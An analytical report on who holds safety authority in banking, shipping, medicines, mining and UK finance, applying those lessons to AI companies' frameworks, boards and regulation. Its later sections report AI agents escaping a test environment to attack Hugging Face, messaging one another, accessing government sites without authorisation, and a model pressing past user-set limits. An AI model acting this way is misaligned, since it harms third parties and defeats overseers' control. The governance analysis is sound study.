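Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by also tracking changes within each bank over time, so the result could not come only from banks that had always been cautious. But a new chief executive might make a bank more cautious and promote its risk officer in the same year. Pay is also ambiguous, since a bank may pay its risk officer well because it already listens to her.

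A later study avoided this problem by using a change in the law. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required American bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. They found no effect of either requirement on risk.

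This weakens the case for requiring banks to appoint a risk officer more than it weakens the case for protecting the officer. A bank that appoints one only because the law requires it can still give her a small budget, low pay and little influence. Regulators were also watching all large banks more closely after the crisis, which may have left less for a new risk officer to improve.

### From loans to aircraft and reactors

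The bank evidence on incentives is the part most likely to apply to physical hazards. A trader's bonus and an aircraft programme's delivery date both give managers a reason to want approval, and a risk officer or an engineer may hesitate to refuse someone who controls their pay.

Dangers are often easier to detect in banking than in engineering. A bank can list its loans every day and set a limit in dollars, so a risk officer often knows when someone has exceeded it. The auditors at Davis-Besse did not know that acid was eating through the reactor head, and higher pay or a guaranteed job would not have helped them find out. Engineers also have fewer ways to undo a mistake. A bank may be able to sell part of a risky position in a few days, though perhaps at a loss, whereas a flaw in an aircraft's design can be in hundreds of aircraft before anyone finds it.

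The measures of success also differ, because share returns reflect only what shareholders lose. A risk officer who improves a bank's share price might still allow more danger than the public would accept. The bank studies give some reason to protect safety staff from the managers they check, but they cannot show how much safer this would make an aircraft or a reactor.

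## Named individuals with legal duties and access to the board

Boeing's certification unit has more than 1,000 members, so when a dangerous design gets through, it can be hard to say who should have stopped it. Some laws and industry codes instead put a safety duty on one named person, and usually give that person access to the company's most senior leaders. Shipping companies, drug makers, mining companies and British financial firms have people in this position.

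The duties of these named individuals vary widely by industry. In shipping, the named person is someone ashore to whom the crew can report problems. In drug manufacturing, the named person must sign for each batch of medicine before the company can sell it. In mining and finance, the named person answers for a failure after it happens, and in British finance they can be fined.

Global Tailings Review's *Addressing the Organisational Weaknesses that Contribute to Disaster* (2020) argues that accountability means something only if one can say to whom a person is accountable, for what, and how others hold them to it. This is a useful test for all of these roles.

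### Ships: someone ashore to tell

The International Safety Management Code grew out of concern in the 1980s about badly run shipping companies, according to IIMS's *The role of a DPA* (2020). Earlier British rules had already required some shipowners to name a person ashore to oversee their ships, as *MSIS 2 International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships* explains. The ship captains' association AFCAN credits the British delegation with keeping the idea in the international code. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted the Code in 1993.

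The Code requires every company to have a designated person ashore with direct access to the highest level of management. This person monitors safety and pollution prevention on each ship and makes sure the ship has enough resources and support from shore. AFCAN takes "highest level" to include the people who make financial decisions, which makes sense because a captain who reports a worn-out pump usually needs money to replace it.

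The Code gives the designated person no power to keep a ship in port and no protection against dismissal, and it sets no personal penalty for failure. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency told companies that the regulations did not specify who the person should be or what qualifications they needed, though it wanted someone with experience of operating ships. The international agency has since published guidance on qualifications, but a company could still give the title to someone too junior to argue with the chief executive.

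### Medicines: a signature before sale

European law has required medicine manufacturers to have a qualified person since the 1970s. Every licensed manufacturer must name at least one, and the law sets the education and experience they need, according to *Will the EU Concept of a Qualified Person spread the World*. The qualified person certifies that the company made and checked each batch in line with national law, the medicine's marketing authorisation and good manufacturing practice.

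If the temperature record for a batch of vaccine has a two-hour gap, the batch stays in the warehouse unless the factory can show that the vaccine hasn't spoiled. The qualified person can refuse to release it without proving any damage. She needs no special access to the board, because managers who want to sell the batch need her approval.

She cannot check everything herself. Under rules in force since April 2016, she must personally ensure a few things but may rely on other people's work for 21 more, such as the starting materials. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* notes that she must have "on-going assurance" that this reliance is justified. Without that requirement, she would be like the Davis-Besse auditors, who praised the cleaning of a reactor head they had not seen.

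Article 52 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires governments to enforce the duties of a drug manufacturer's qualified person through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. They may suspend her as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. The manufacturer can still replace her but must tell the regulator immediately if the change is unexpected, which makes it harder to remove her quietly for refusing a batch.

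### Mines and banks: someone to hold responsible

In 2019, a dam holding tailings, the waste from processing ore, collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 272 people. In response, the mining industry's international council, the UN Environment Programme and an investors' group convened the Global Tailings Review, which produced the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* in 2020. The council's members have committed to following the standard, although it is not a law.

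The standard calls for an accountable executive, who answers for the safety of tailings facilities and for limiting harm to people and the environment if one fails. The executive reports to the chief executive on these matters and communicates regularly with the board. Separate engineers handle the technical work. The board must record how it holds the executive accountable, but the standard sets no penalty, so the company decides what happens after a failure.

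In Sustainable Investor's *Mining on Journey to Holistic Approach to Tailings Management*, the mining council says companies now appoint these executives at the highest level. Someone that senior can get money for repairs, but may also be responsible for the mine's output. The role therefore makes commercial management answerable for safety without separating the two.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime began in 2016, in response to the financial crisis. Firms need a regulator's approval for their senior managers and must state what each one is responsible for. If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise her unless she took reasonable steps to prevent it. She must also tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know, which gives her a way to report concerns outside the firm.

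| | Designated person ashore | Qualified person | Accountable executive | UK senior manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Highest level of management | Managers must come to her | Chief executive and board | Already senior, and must keep regulators informed |
| **Power to stop** | None under the Code | Can withhold any batch | Only what the job provides | Only what the job provides |
| **Personal sanction** | None under the Code | Suspension or discipline | Up to the company | Fine, public censure or ban |
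| **Protection against dismissal** | None under the Code | Regulator must hear of a sudden replacement | General protection for whistleblowers | The same, with extra safeguards for bank risk officers |

### What happens if the named person does nothing

Requiring a named person's signature is the strongest of these safeguards because the activity stops if that person does nothing. If each of these people left a worrying report unread from Friday until Monday, the ship would sail, the mine would keep operating and the bank would keep trading, but the medicine would stay in the warehouse without a signature to release it.

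Managers will press the qualified person to sign, so she needs more protection than someone who only gives advice. She may also refuse too often, because she does not bear the consequences of delay.

A designated person relies on other people to report problems to her. Once they have told her, they may feel they have done their part. If she fears blame, she has a reason not to ask too many questions, because she could not later deny knowing about a problem she may have been unable to fix.

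The threat of punishment gives managers who already control staff and budgets a larger personal share of the loss from an accident. But it works only if they expect the regulator to act, and it rewards them for looking careful as well as being careful.

### The loss of El Faro

The cargo ship El Faro left Jacksonville, Florida, for Puerto Rico on 29 September 2015. It sank near the eye of Hurricane Joaquin on 1 October, killing all 33 people aboard. The head of the US Coast Guard, reviewing the investigation in the agency's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017), thought the most prominent cause was the captain's decision to sail close to a Category 3 hurricane. The ship's mates recommended a change of course on successive watches, but the captain did not take their advice.

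The ship's operator, TOTE Services, had a designated person ashore. A former holder of that role told investigators that the company had deliberately stopped helping captains plan for heavy weather and track and avoid storms. The company's operations manual left weather planning entirely to the captain, although its ships regularly crossed a hurricane zone. The head of the Coast Guard called the decision to drop this support "irresponsible and inexcusable".

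A central part of the designated person's job is making sure that ships have support from shore. Direct access to top management did not prevent TOTE from withdrawing this support, whether or not anyone in the role objected. The former designated person had also been the company's manager of safety and operations, so he may have been monitoring work he helped to run.

The mates could in principle have called the designated person themselves, but they would have had to bypass their captain, while at sea, and appeal to a company that had left the matter to him. The captain phoned the designated person on the last morning, when the ship was already flooding and had lost propulsion.

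*Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists inadequate company oversight and the company's safety management system among the safety issues. The NTSB ruled out the decision to leave Jacksonville as a cause of the sinking, and the storm's path was unusually hard to predict, so requiring the designated person to approve each departure might not have saved the ship. A better rule might have required the captain and someone ashore to review the route together whenever a hurricane came within a set distance, and the ship to turn away unless both agreed to continue.

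Outside oversight failed as well as the company's own safety system. The Coast Guard had delegated many ship inspections to the American Bureau of Shipping, a private organisation that sets and checks standards for ships. The bureau had repeatedly missed or failed to resolve long-standing faults on ships, and the Coast Guard had not supervised it adequately. The Coast Guard's investigators recommended a civil penalty against TOTE, but no criminal prosecution and no action against any mariner's licence, PassageMaker reported.

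### Who the UK regime has punished

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, has released figures on its investigations of senior managers under the regime. The 2024 figures run to October.

| Year | Investigations opened | Investigations closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 6 |
| 2023 | 11 | 10 |
| 2024 | 1 | 16 |

The FCA gave outcomes for 30 of the 32 closed cases involving senior managers. Two ended in a fine or public censure, none in a ban, and 28 (93%) in no formal action. The FCA's chief executive had told a House of Lords committee that only a third of cases should end without action, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024).

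The FCA has since become more active. It opened seven investigations of senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025, three of them into chief executives, according to Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* (2025). The law firm suspects that the seven managers worked at smaller firms, where it is probably easier to connect a failure to one person.

In the year to March 2026, the FCA fined 18 individuals a total of about £7.0 million and seven firms about £122 million (FCA, *Enforcement data*). These totals cover all kinds of misconduct and do not show how many of the 18 were senior managers. In that year and the one before, the FCA did not use its power to change a senior manager's approval without the firm's consent.

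About 0.02% of senior manager posts are under investigation at any time, according to Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA*. If the 23 investigations open in late 2024 made up that share, there were about 115,000 posts. With two penalties in 34 months, each post's chance of a penalty was about 1 in 160,000 a year. Even if every fine were £350,000, fines would average only about £2 per post per year.

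That average includes managers whose firms did nothing wrong, and the risk must be much higher after a serious failure. An investigation can also last long enough to damage the career of someone who is never fined. FCA cases of all kinds that closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted an average of 62 months.

Most of the best-known penalties have been for withholding information from regulators. The FCA fined Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise, £350,000 because he took more than seven months to tell it about a tax penalty. In April 2026 it decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, who runs a small investment bank, £99,600 for failing to disclose action by foreign regulators. He has referred the case to a tribunal, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*.

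An exception came in 2023, when the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined a former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 for failing to manage the risks of moving the bank to a new computer system. His case is closer to the work of a technical authority because he was fined for controlling a risk poorly rather than for staying silent afterwards.

### Scapegoats, paperwork and unwilling candidates

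One objection to naming an individual is that it creates a scapegoat. A company can give the title to someone with little power and blame that person when a budget cut made by others causes an accident. The designated person ashore is the most exposed to this risk, because the Code gives the role broad duties but no power to stop a voyage. Mining companies and British banks reduce the risk by naming senior people, and drug makers do so by giving the qualified person a veto.

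The official record contains little sign of scapegoating. British regulators closed nearly all their senior manager cases without action, and the El Faro investigators proposed a penalty against the company. But enforcement figures would not show whether a company had quietly forced someone out.

Blame may also fall on more junior people. Firms sent the FCA 5,933 reports of broken conduct rules in 2024, of which 31 concerned senior managers, according to City AM's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low*. Firms write these reports themselves, and employees may be reluctant to report their own bosses. However, the low share doesn't prove favouritism, because senior managers are a small minority of staff.

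A powerful executive can become a scapegoat too, if she cannot control what she answers for. The Mills Review, a study of artificial intelligence in retail finance, raises this concern, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). When an AI system acts largely by itself and people only monitor it, it may be clear which manager is accountable, but she may struggle to control the system or prove that she took reasonable steps.

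The second objection is that personal liability produces defensive paperwork. Suppose a manager can afford either repairs or better records. Repairs would cut the yearly chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1%. Better records would leave it at 2%, but cut the chance that a regulator penalises her after a failure from 50% to 10%. Her yearly chance of a penalty would be 0.5% with repairs and 0.2% with better records, so she is better off improving the records. If regulators checked the equipment and ignored the extra paperwork, her chance of a penalty with better records would be 1%, and she would choose the repairs.

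The British government has accepted part of this criticism. A bill before Parliament in July 2026 would remove the statutory requirement for statements of responsibilities, leaving regulators to decide when firms need them. It would also let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying regulators instead of waiting for approval. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, which sells help with the administrative burden, hopes the wider reforms will remove at least half of it.

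Some of the paperwork is worth keeping. Before the Macondo blowout, a one-page statement could have settled who was accountable for BP's drilling safety standards, provided the person it named knew about it and had the authority to act.

The third objection is that good candidates will refuse the job. Penalties are rare, which suggests candidates have little to fear but is also a reason to doubt that the threat changes anyone's behaviour. According to Latham & Watkins, British regulators say the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. But the regulators are judging their own system, and few fines could mean either that managers behave well or that regulators seldom catch misconduct.

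Filled posts don't settle the matter, because they don't show who turned the job down. Some refusals would be useful. If an experienced engineer declines to become the accountable executive because the company won't give her the money or staff to make its dams safe, the board should hear her reasons before offering the job to someone less demanding.

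## Who holds safety judgment inside AI companies

The law specifies what a drug maker's qualified person must sign, but AI companies have mostly designed their own safety roles. Most large developers publish a frontier safety framework, a document that lists the model capabilities they treat as dangerous and the safeguards these require. Some frameworks also identify who decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

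Someone might need to stop a model during training, when staff start using it, or before customers get it. The power to block releases covers only the last of these. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A right to block releases would not have prevented this, because the models were still being tested.

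### From OpenAI's research leads to its chief executive

OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. The research leads for these areas report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to a company statement in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes the rest of the chain. Suppose tests suggest that a new model can break into well-defended computer systems.

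1. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel that reviews evidence about severe risks.
2. The group decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability, or asks for more tests. High means that the model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical that it could create an entirely new one.
3. Staff write a second report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain.
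4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or different terms of release.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level it also needs them during development, so the group's choice of label affects whether safeguards are required during training.

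The advisory group has little protection from the chief executive it advises. He chooses its chair and appoints its members for one-year terms, so a member who opposes a lucrative release might not be reappointed. He can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

The group does make the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, so a manager cannot avoid a review by declaring that a model doesn't need one. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA's technical authority to have a similar power, that of deciding what counts as an anomaly.

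The advisory group also recommends changes to the framework, and the chief executive decides whether to adopt them. He therefore controls both the requirements and the exceptions to them, as the Shuttle programme did before 2003. The comparison is inexact because a chief executive answers for the whole company's losses and a programme manager does not. But Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, which may make delays especially unwelcome to its leaders.

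The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more cautious than the competitor. This resembles a waiver, except that another company's behaviour can be the reason for granting it.

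Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. OpenAI also commits to recording the group's reasoning and publishing its own reasons for major releases. However, the framework does not require the chief executive to answer the group in writing when he overrules it, whereas NASA's formal dissent process would.

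OpenAI had planned to update its safety framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It then rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity without having made the update, according to the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain (2026). By then the company had announced a rewrite of the framework, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

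OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Staff may take the results to the Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. This brings safety review into the earlier stages. But if taking results to the group is optional, the people running a project may be able to avoid a second opinion.

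### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. According to Constantin, the company described the change as streamlining before its share offering, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

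OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and pointed to the research leads who report to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin added that both sides agree on the division of work by subject.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. For safety, it matters more whether someone still combines the evidence from different subjects. A model might be only moderately good at finding software flaws and at working alone, but dangerous because it can do both. At Davis-Besse, nobody put the separate warning signs together.

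Jain could do this for OpenAI, because all the research leads report to her. The Safety Advisory Group could too, but it relies on reports that other people prepare. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists a head of preparedness and a head of safety systems among the people who may propose changes to it. Knowing who is now head of preparedness, and which staff report to that person, would settle much of the dispute.

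### The foundation's power to halt a release

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed it to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and can appoint and remove its directors.

The officials attached conditions. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the ones that matter most for safety:

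- The Safety and Security Committee stays part of the foundation's board. It oversees safety in the development and release of models.
- The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow release.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company. He may attend the meetings of its board as an observer, and he receives the information that its directors regularly get.
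- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

The second condition makes the committee much stronger than the advisory group. The committee can stop a release that the chief executive has approved, and he does not appoint its members. It is also not bound by the company's definition of a dangerous model, so it can act on a risk that the framework overlooked.

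The committee's power over training is less certain. It could argue that it oversees development and that pausing a training run is a safeguard it may require. OpenAI could reply that halting a release is the strongest step listed in the conditions. Not For Private Gain notes that the committee also has a right to approve company actions relating to safety and security, but that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets that phrase. The foundation also has not published the board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

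The committee also needs to know when to act. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, though the agreements require the company to provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. The chair sees the same information as the company's directors, but that information may leave out serious problems, as BP's board reports did before Texas City. A few investigators who could interview researchers and read test records would help the committee check what managers tell it.

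### Who sits on the committee

OpenAI's safety committee initially included the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024), who left the committee later that year. By late 2025 it had four members, according to SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. The chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other three also sat on OpenAI's board, so they were overseeing decisions for which they shared responsibility as directors.

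The agreements gave the foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board. It chose Paul Christiano on 9 September. He also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will take no part in OpenAI matters or any model evaluations. This avoids one conflict of interest, but it keeps a leading expert out of the government's tests.

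Christiano's views make him an unlikely choice for a company that wanted a compliant director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

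If the committee's other members have stayed the same, it still has three company directors and two directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board. According to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the foundation board's 11 directors are independent of the company's board.

Shared directors hear about product plans early and can carry the committee's concerns into the company's boardroom. Their legal duty to put the mission first on safety questions is meant to reduce the conflict. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most work) benefits all of humanity, so a director could defend almost any early release by saying that people will benefit from it sooner. It would be hard to prove that she was really thinking about the share price.

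The attorneys general can enforce the agreements from outside. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may change how a company behaves, but it is far too slow a way to settle whether a training run already under way should continue.

### Anthropic and the companies that publish less

Under the 2025 version of the scaling policy at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decisions on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors.

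On paper, this separates the requirements from the chief executive more clearly than OpenAI's framework does. But an officer who owes her job to the chief executive may find it hard to disagree with him, and the trust's influence depends on which directors it chooses. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public and will have to disclose in its prospectus who controls the company, so the prospectus should be a good source on how much power the trust has.

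*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of developers. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supports each score with quotations and reasons. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the people responsible.

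| Measure | Result across the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| Overall score | Median 18%, from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | Median 20% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%; the other eight 0% |
| Internal audit | Seven companies 0% |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the eight companies that scored zero for an executive risk officer. The frameworks also tend to be vague about who makes the final decision or can veto it, and many companies say only that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development. An outsider could not tell from such a framework whom to blame if the company carried on.

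Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. Such a company can score higher than any of those it copies. For example, if one company scored 80% on audit and 0% on board oversight, and another scored 0% on audit and 60% on board oversight, they would average 40% and 30% with equal weights. A company that copied the first one's audit practice and the second one's board oversight would average 70%.

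The gap between the median and this best-practice score is widest for governance. This is partly encouraging, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without solving a hard research problem, but it also makes the absence of these roles harder to excuse.

But the scores measure what companies promise in writing. OpenAI scored zero for a risk officer although it has a head of safety, and a company with an elaborate framework might not follow it. Some of the researchers had also helped write the standard they used to judge the companies. The comparison is better evidence of what outsiders can hold a company to than of how safely it works.

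### The four layers of the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers.

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and after release. Companies should also make sure that models do not hack into systems.
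2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

This arrangement is close to the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines, with an outside auditor added. The main strength of the fourth layer is that the committee hears the auditors' findings directly rather than through managers' summaries. Whether OpenAI's safety committee qualifies depends on how strictly one reads "independent", since most of its members may also be company directors.

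The accord is voluntary and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), leaves open whether its measures should eventually become law. It does not name anyone who can halt a training run or a release. A board committee that must ensure that problems are fixed might reasonably claim that power, but a chief executive could say that the company is fixing the problem while training continues.

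OpenAI has started to bring in outside evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro reports that evaluators can get access to unfinished models, source code, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible for them. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

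With this access, the evaluators do not have to rely on the company's paperwork the way the Davis-Besse auditors did. But they only assess and report, so if METR found a serious fault halfway through the run, someone at OpenAI would still have to decide whether to stop.

### What the laws require

The European Union's code of practice gives developers of the most capable AI models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Under the code, they should also assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring the managers, and providing assurance that these arrangements work. This implies some separation between managing risk and checking how it is managed, although each company chooses who fills these roles.

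OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives oversight for EU purposes to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for the details of release decisions, which the chief executive makes. The Irish directors therefore have a duty to oversee his decisions but no stated right to reject them.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to cover models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a delay would cost $10 million, the company would save money by going ahead and paying the maximum fine for up to nine violations. The fine is not the only deterrent, because bad publicity or a lawsuit could cost the company much more.

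Tying the fine to the company's own promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework*, rather than the older *Preparedness Framework*, to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version. The newer framework lacks the older one's commitment to stop development when a model reaches the Critical level, and it applies mostly to models that OpenAI has released. OpenAI (2026) replies, in effect, that the older framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. Both descriptions can be accurate, but in that case OpenAI would not be fined under SB 53 for breaking the stricter promise.

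Illinois goes further than California in one respect by requiring safety audits under SB 315. An audit could reveal that a company had ignored its own advisers, but it would stop a dangerous model only if someone with the power to act on the findings received them in time.

| Source of the power | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Chief executive, unless the board reverses him | Chief executive, unless the board reverses him | Chief executive, unless the board reverses him |
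| Attorneys general agreements | Open to argument | Open to argument | Foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| White House accord | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| EU code and SB 53 | The company, under its own framework | The company, under its own framework | The company, under its own framework |

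The AI Act goes further than the code. It lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company if it refuses. This power covers models on the European market, so it would do little about one still in training in California.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, meaning structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Even an imperfect safety case could be useful if someone outside the training team had to accept it before the run continued.

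## What AI companies' safety authorities did in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. On many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

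This is the best public evidence that the committee has used its power over releases. But as Not For Private Gain points out, the public has no details of when or why it did so. The committee may have waited a day for a missing test result or held back a finished product for a month. It has existed since 2024, so both requests may have come before October 2025, when the attorneys general secured its right to halt a release.

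Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays they were willing to accept. The requests for more data may matter more in practice, because the committee can cause a delay by saying it cannot finish its review, which avoids an open confrontation. But the delay ends as soon as the company supplies the data.

### Who noticed what before the Hugging Face attack

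The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a harder test of OpenAI's organisation, because nobody was asking for permission to release a model. Not For Private Gain has reconstructed what staff knew, mostly from OpenAI's reports and its researchers' public statements.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May | A team saw agents on separate tasks exchanging messages | Staff did not understand the significance |
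| 27 June | Incident responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | OpenAI repaired the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it | OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible |

The responders gave their advice two weeks before the attack. *Not For Private Gain* does not name the manager who accepted their advice or the one who restarted the evaluations on 7 July, so it is unclear whether either decision went to anyone outside the teams running the tests.

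The restart is the more troubling decision. Stopping in June would have meant interrupting work in progress, but by July the crash had already done that, and OpenAI only had to leave the evaluations off until someone could explain what the agents had been doing. Britain's nuclear regulator looks for arrangements in which oversight staff must agree before a reactor restarts. A similar rule at OpenAI might have made one person consider the messages, the June alert and the crash together, though that person could still have approved the restart.

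OpenAI has also acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations. As at Davis-Besse, the people who might have objected did not have all the facts.

It is not publicly known whether the board's safety committee heard about any of these signs before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. If the committee learned only in July about behaviour that staff had seen in May, it could not have used its formal powers to respond during those two months.

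California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His lawsuit names both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the safety committee. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

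California wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court found 80 violations each by the foundation and the company, the total would be only $400,000. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, either of which could matter far more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

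### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI halted some of its work several times that summer and autumn. On 20 July 2026, it disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that tests before its internal release had not detected. OpenAI later restored limited access.

OpenAI paused some training and evaluation in August, when its Astra model approached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In late September, it again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

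These pauses covered training and internal use, where the committee's right to halt work is least certain. OpenAI's managers were therefore willing to stop work that no outside body clearly had the power to stop. But they also decided when to restart, and in September the stated condition was that they themselves were confident.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Jain described a trade-off between giving up too easily at an obstacle and pressing on past the limits the user set. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at not giving up.

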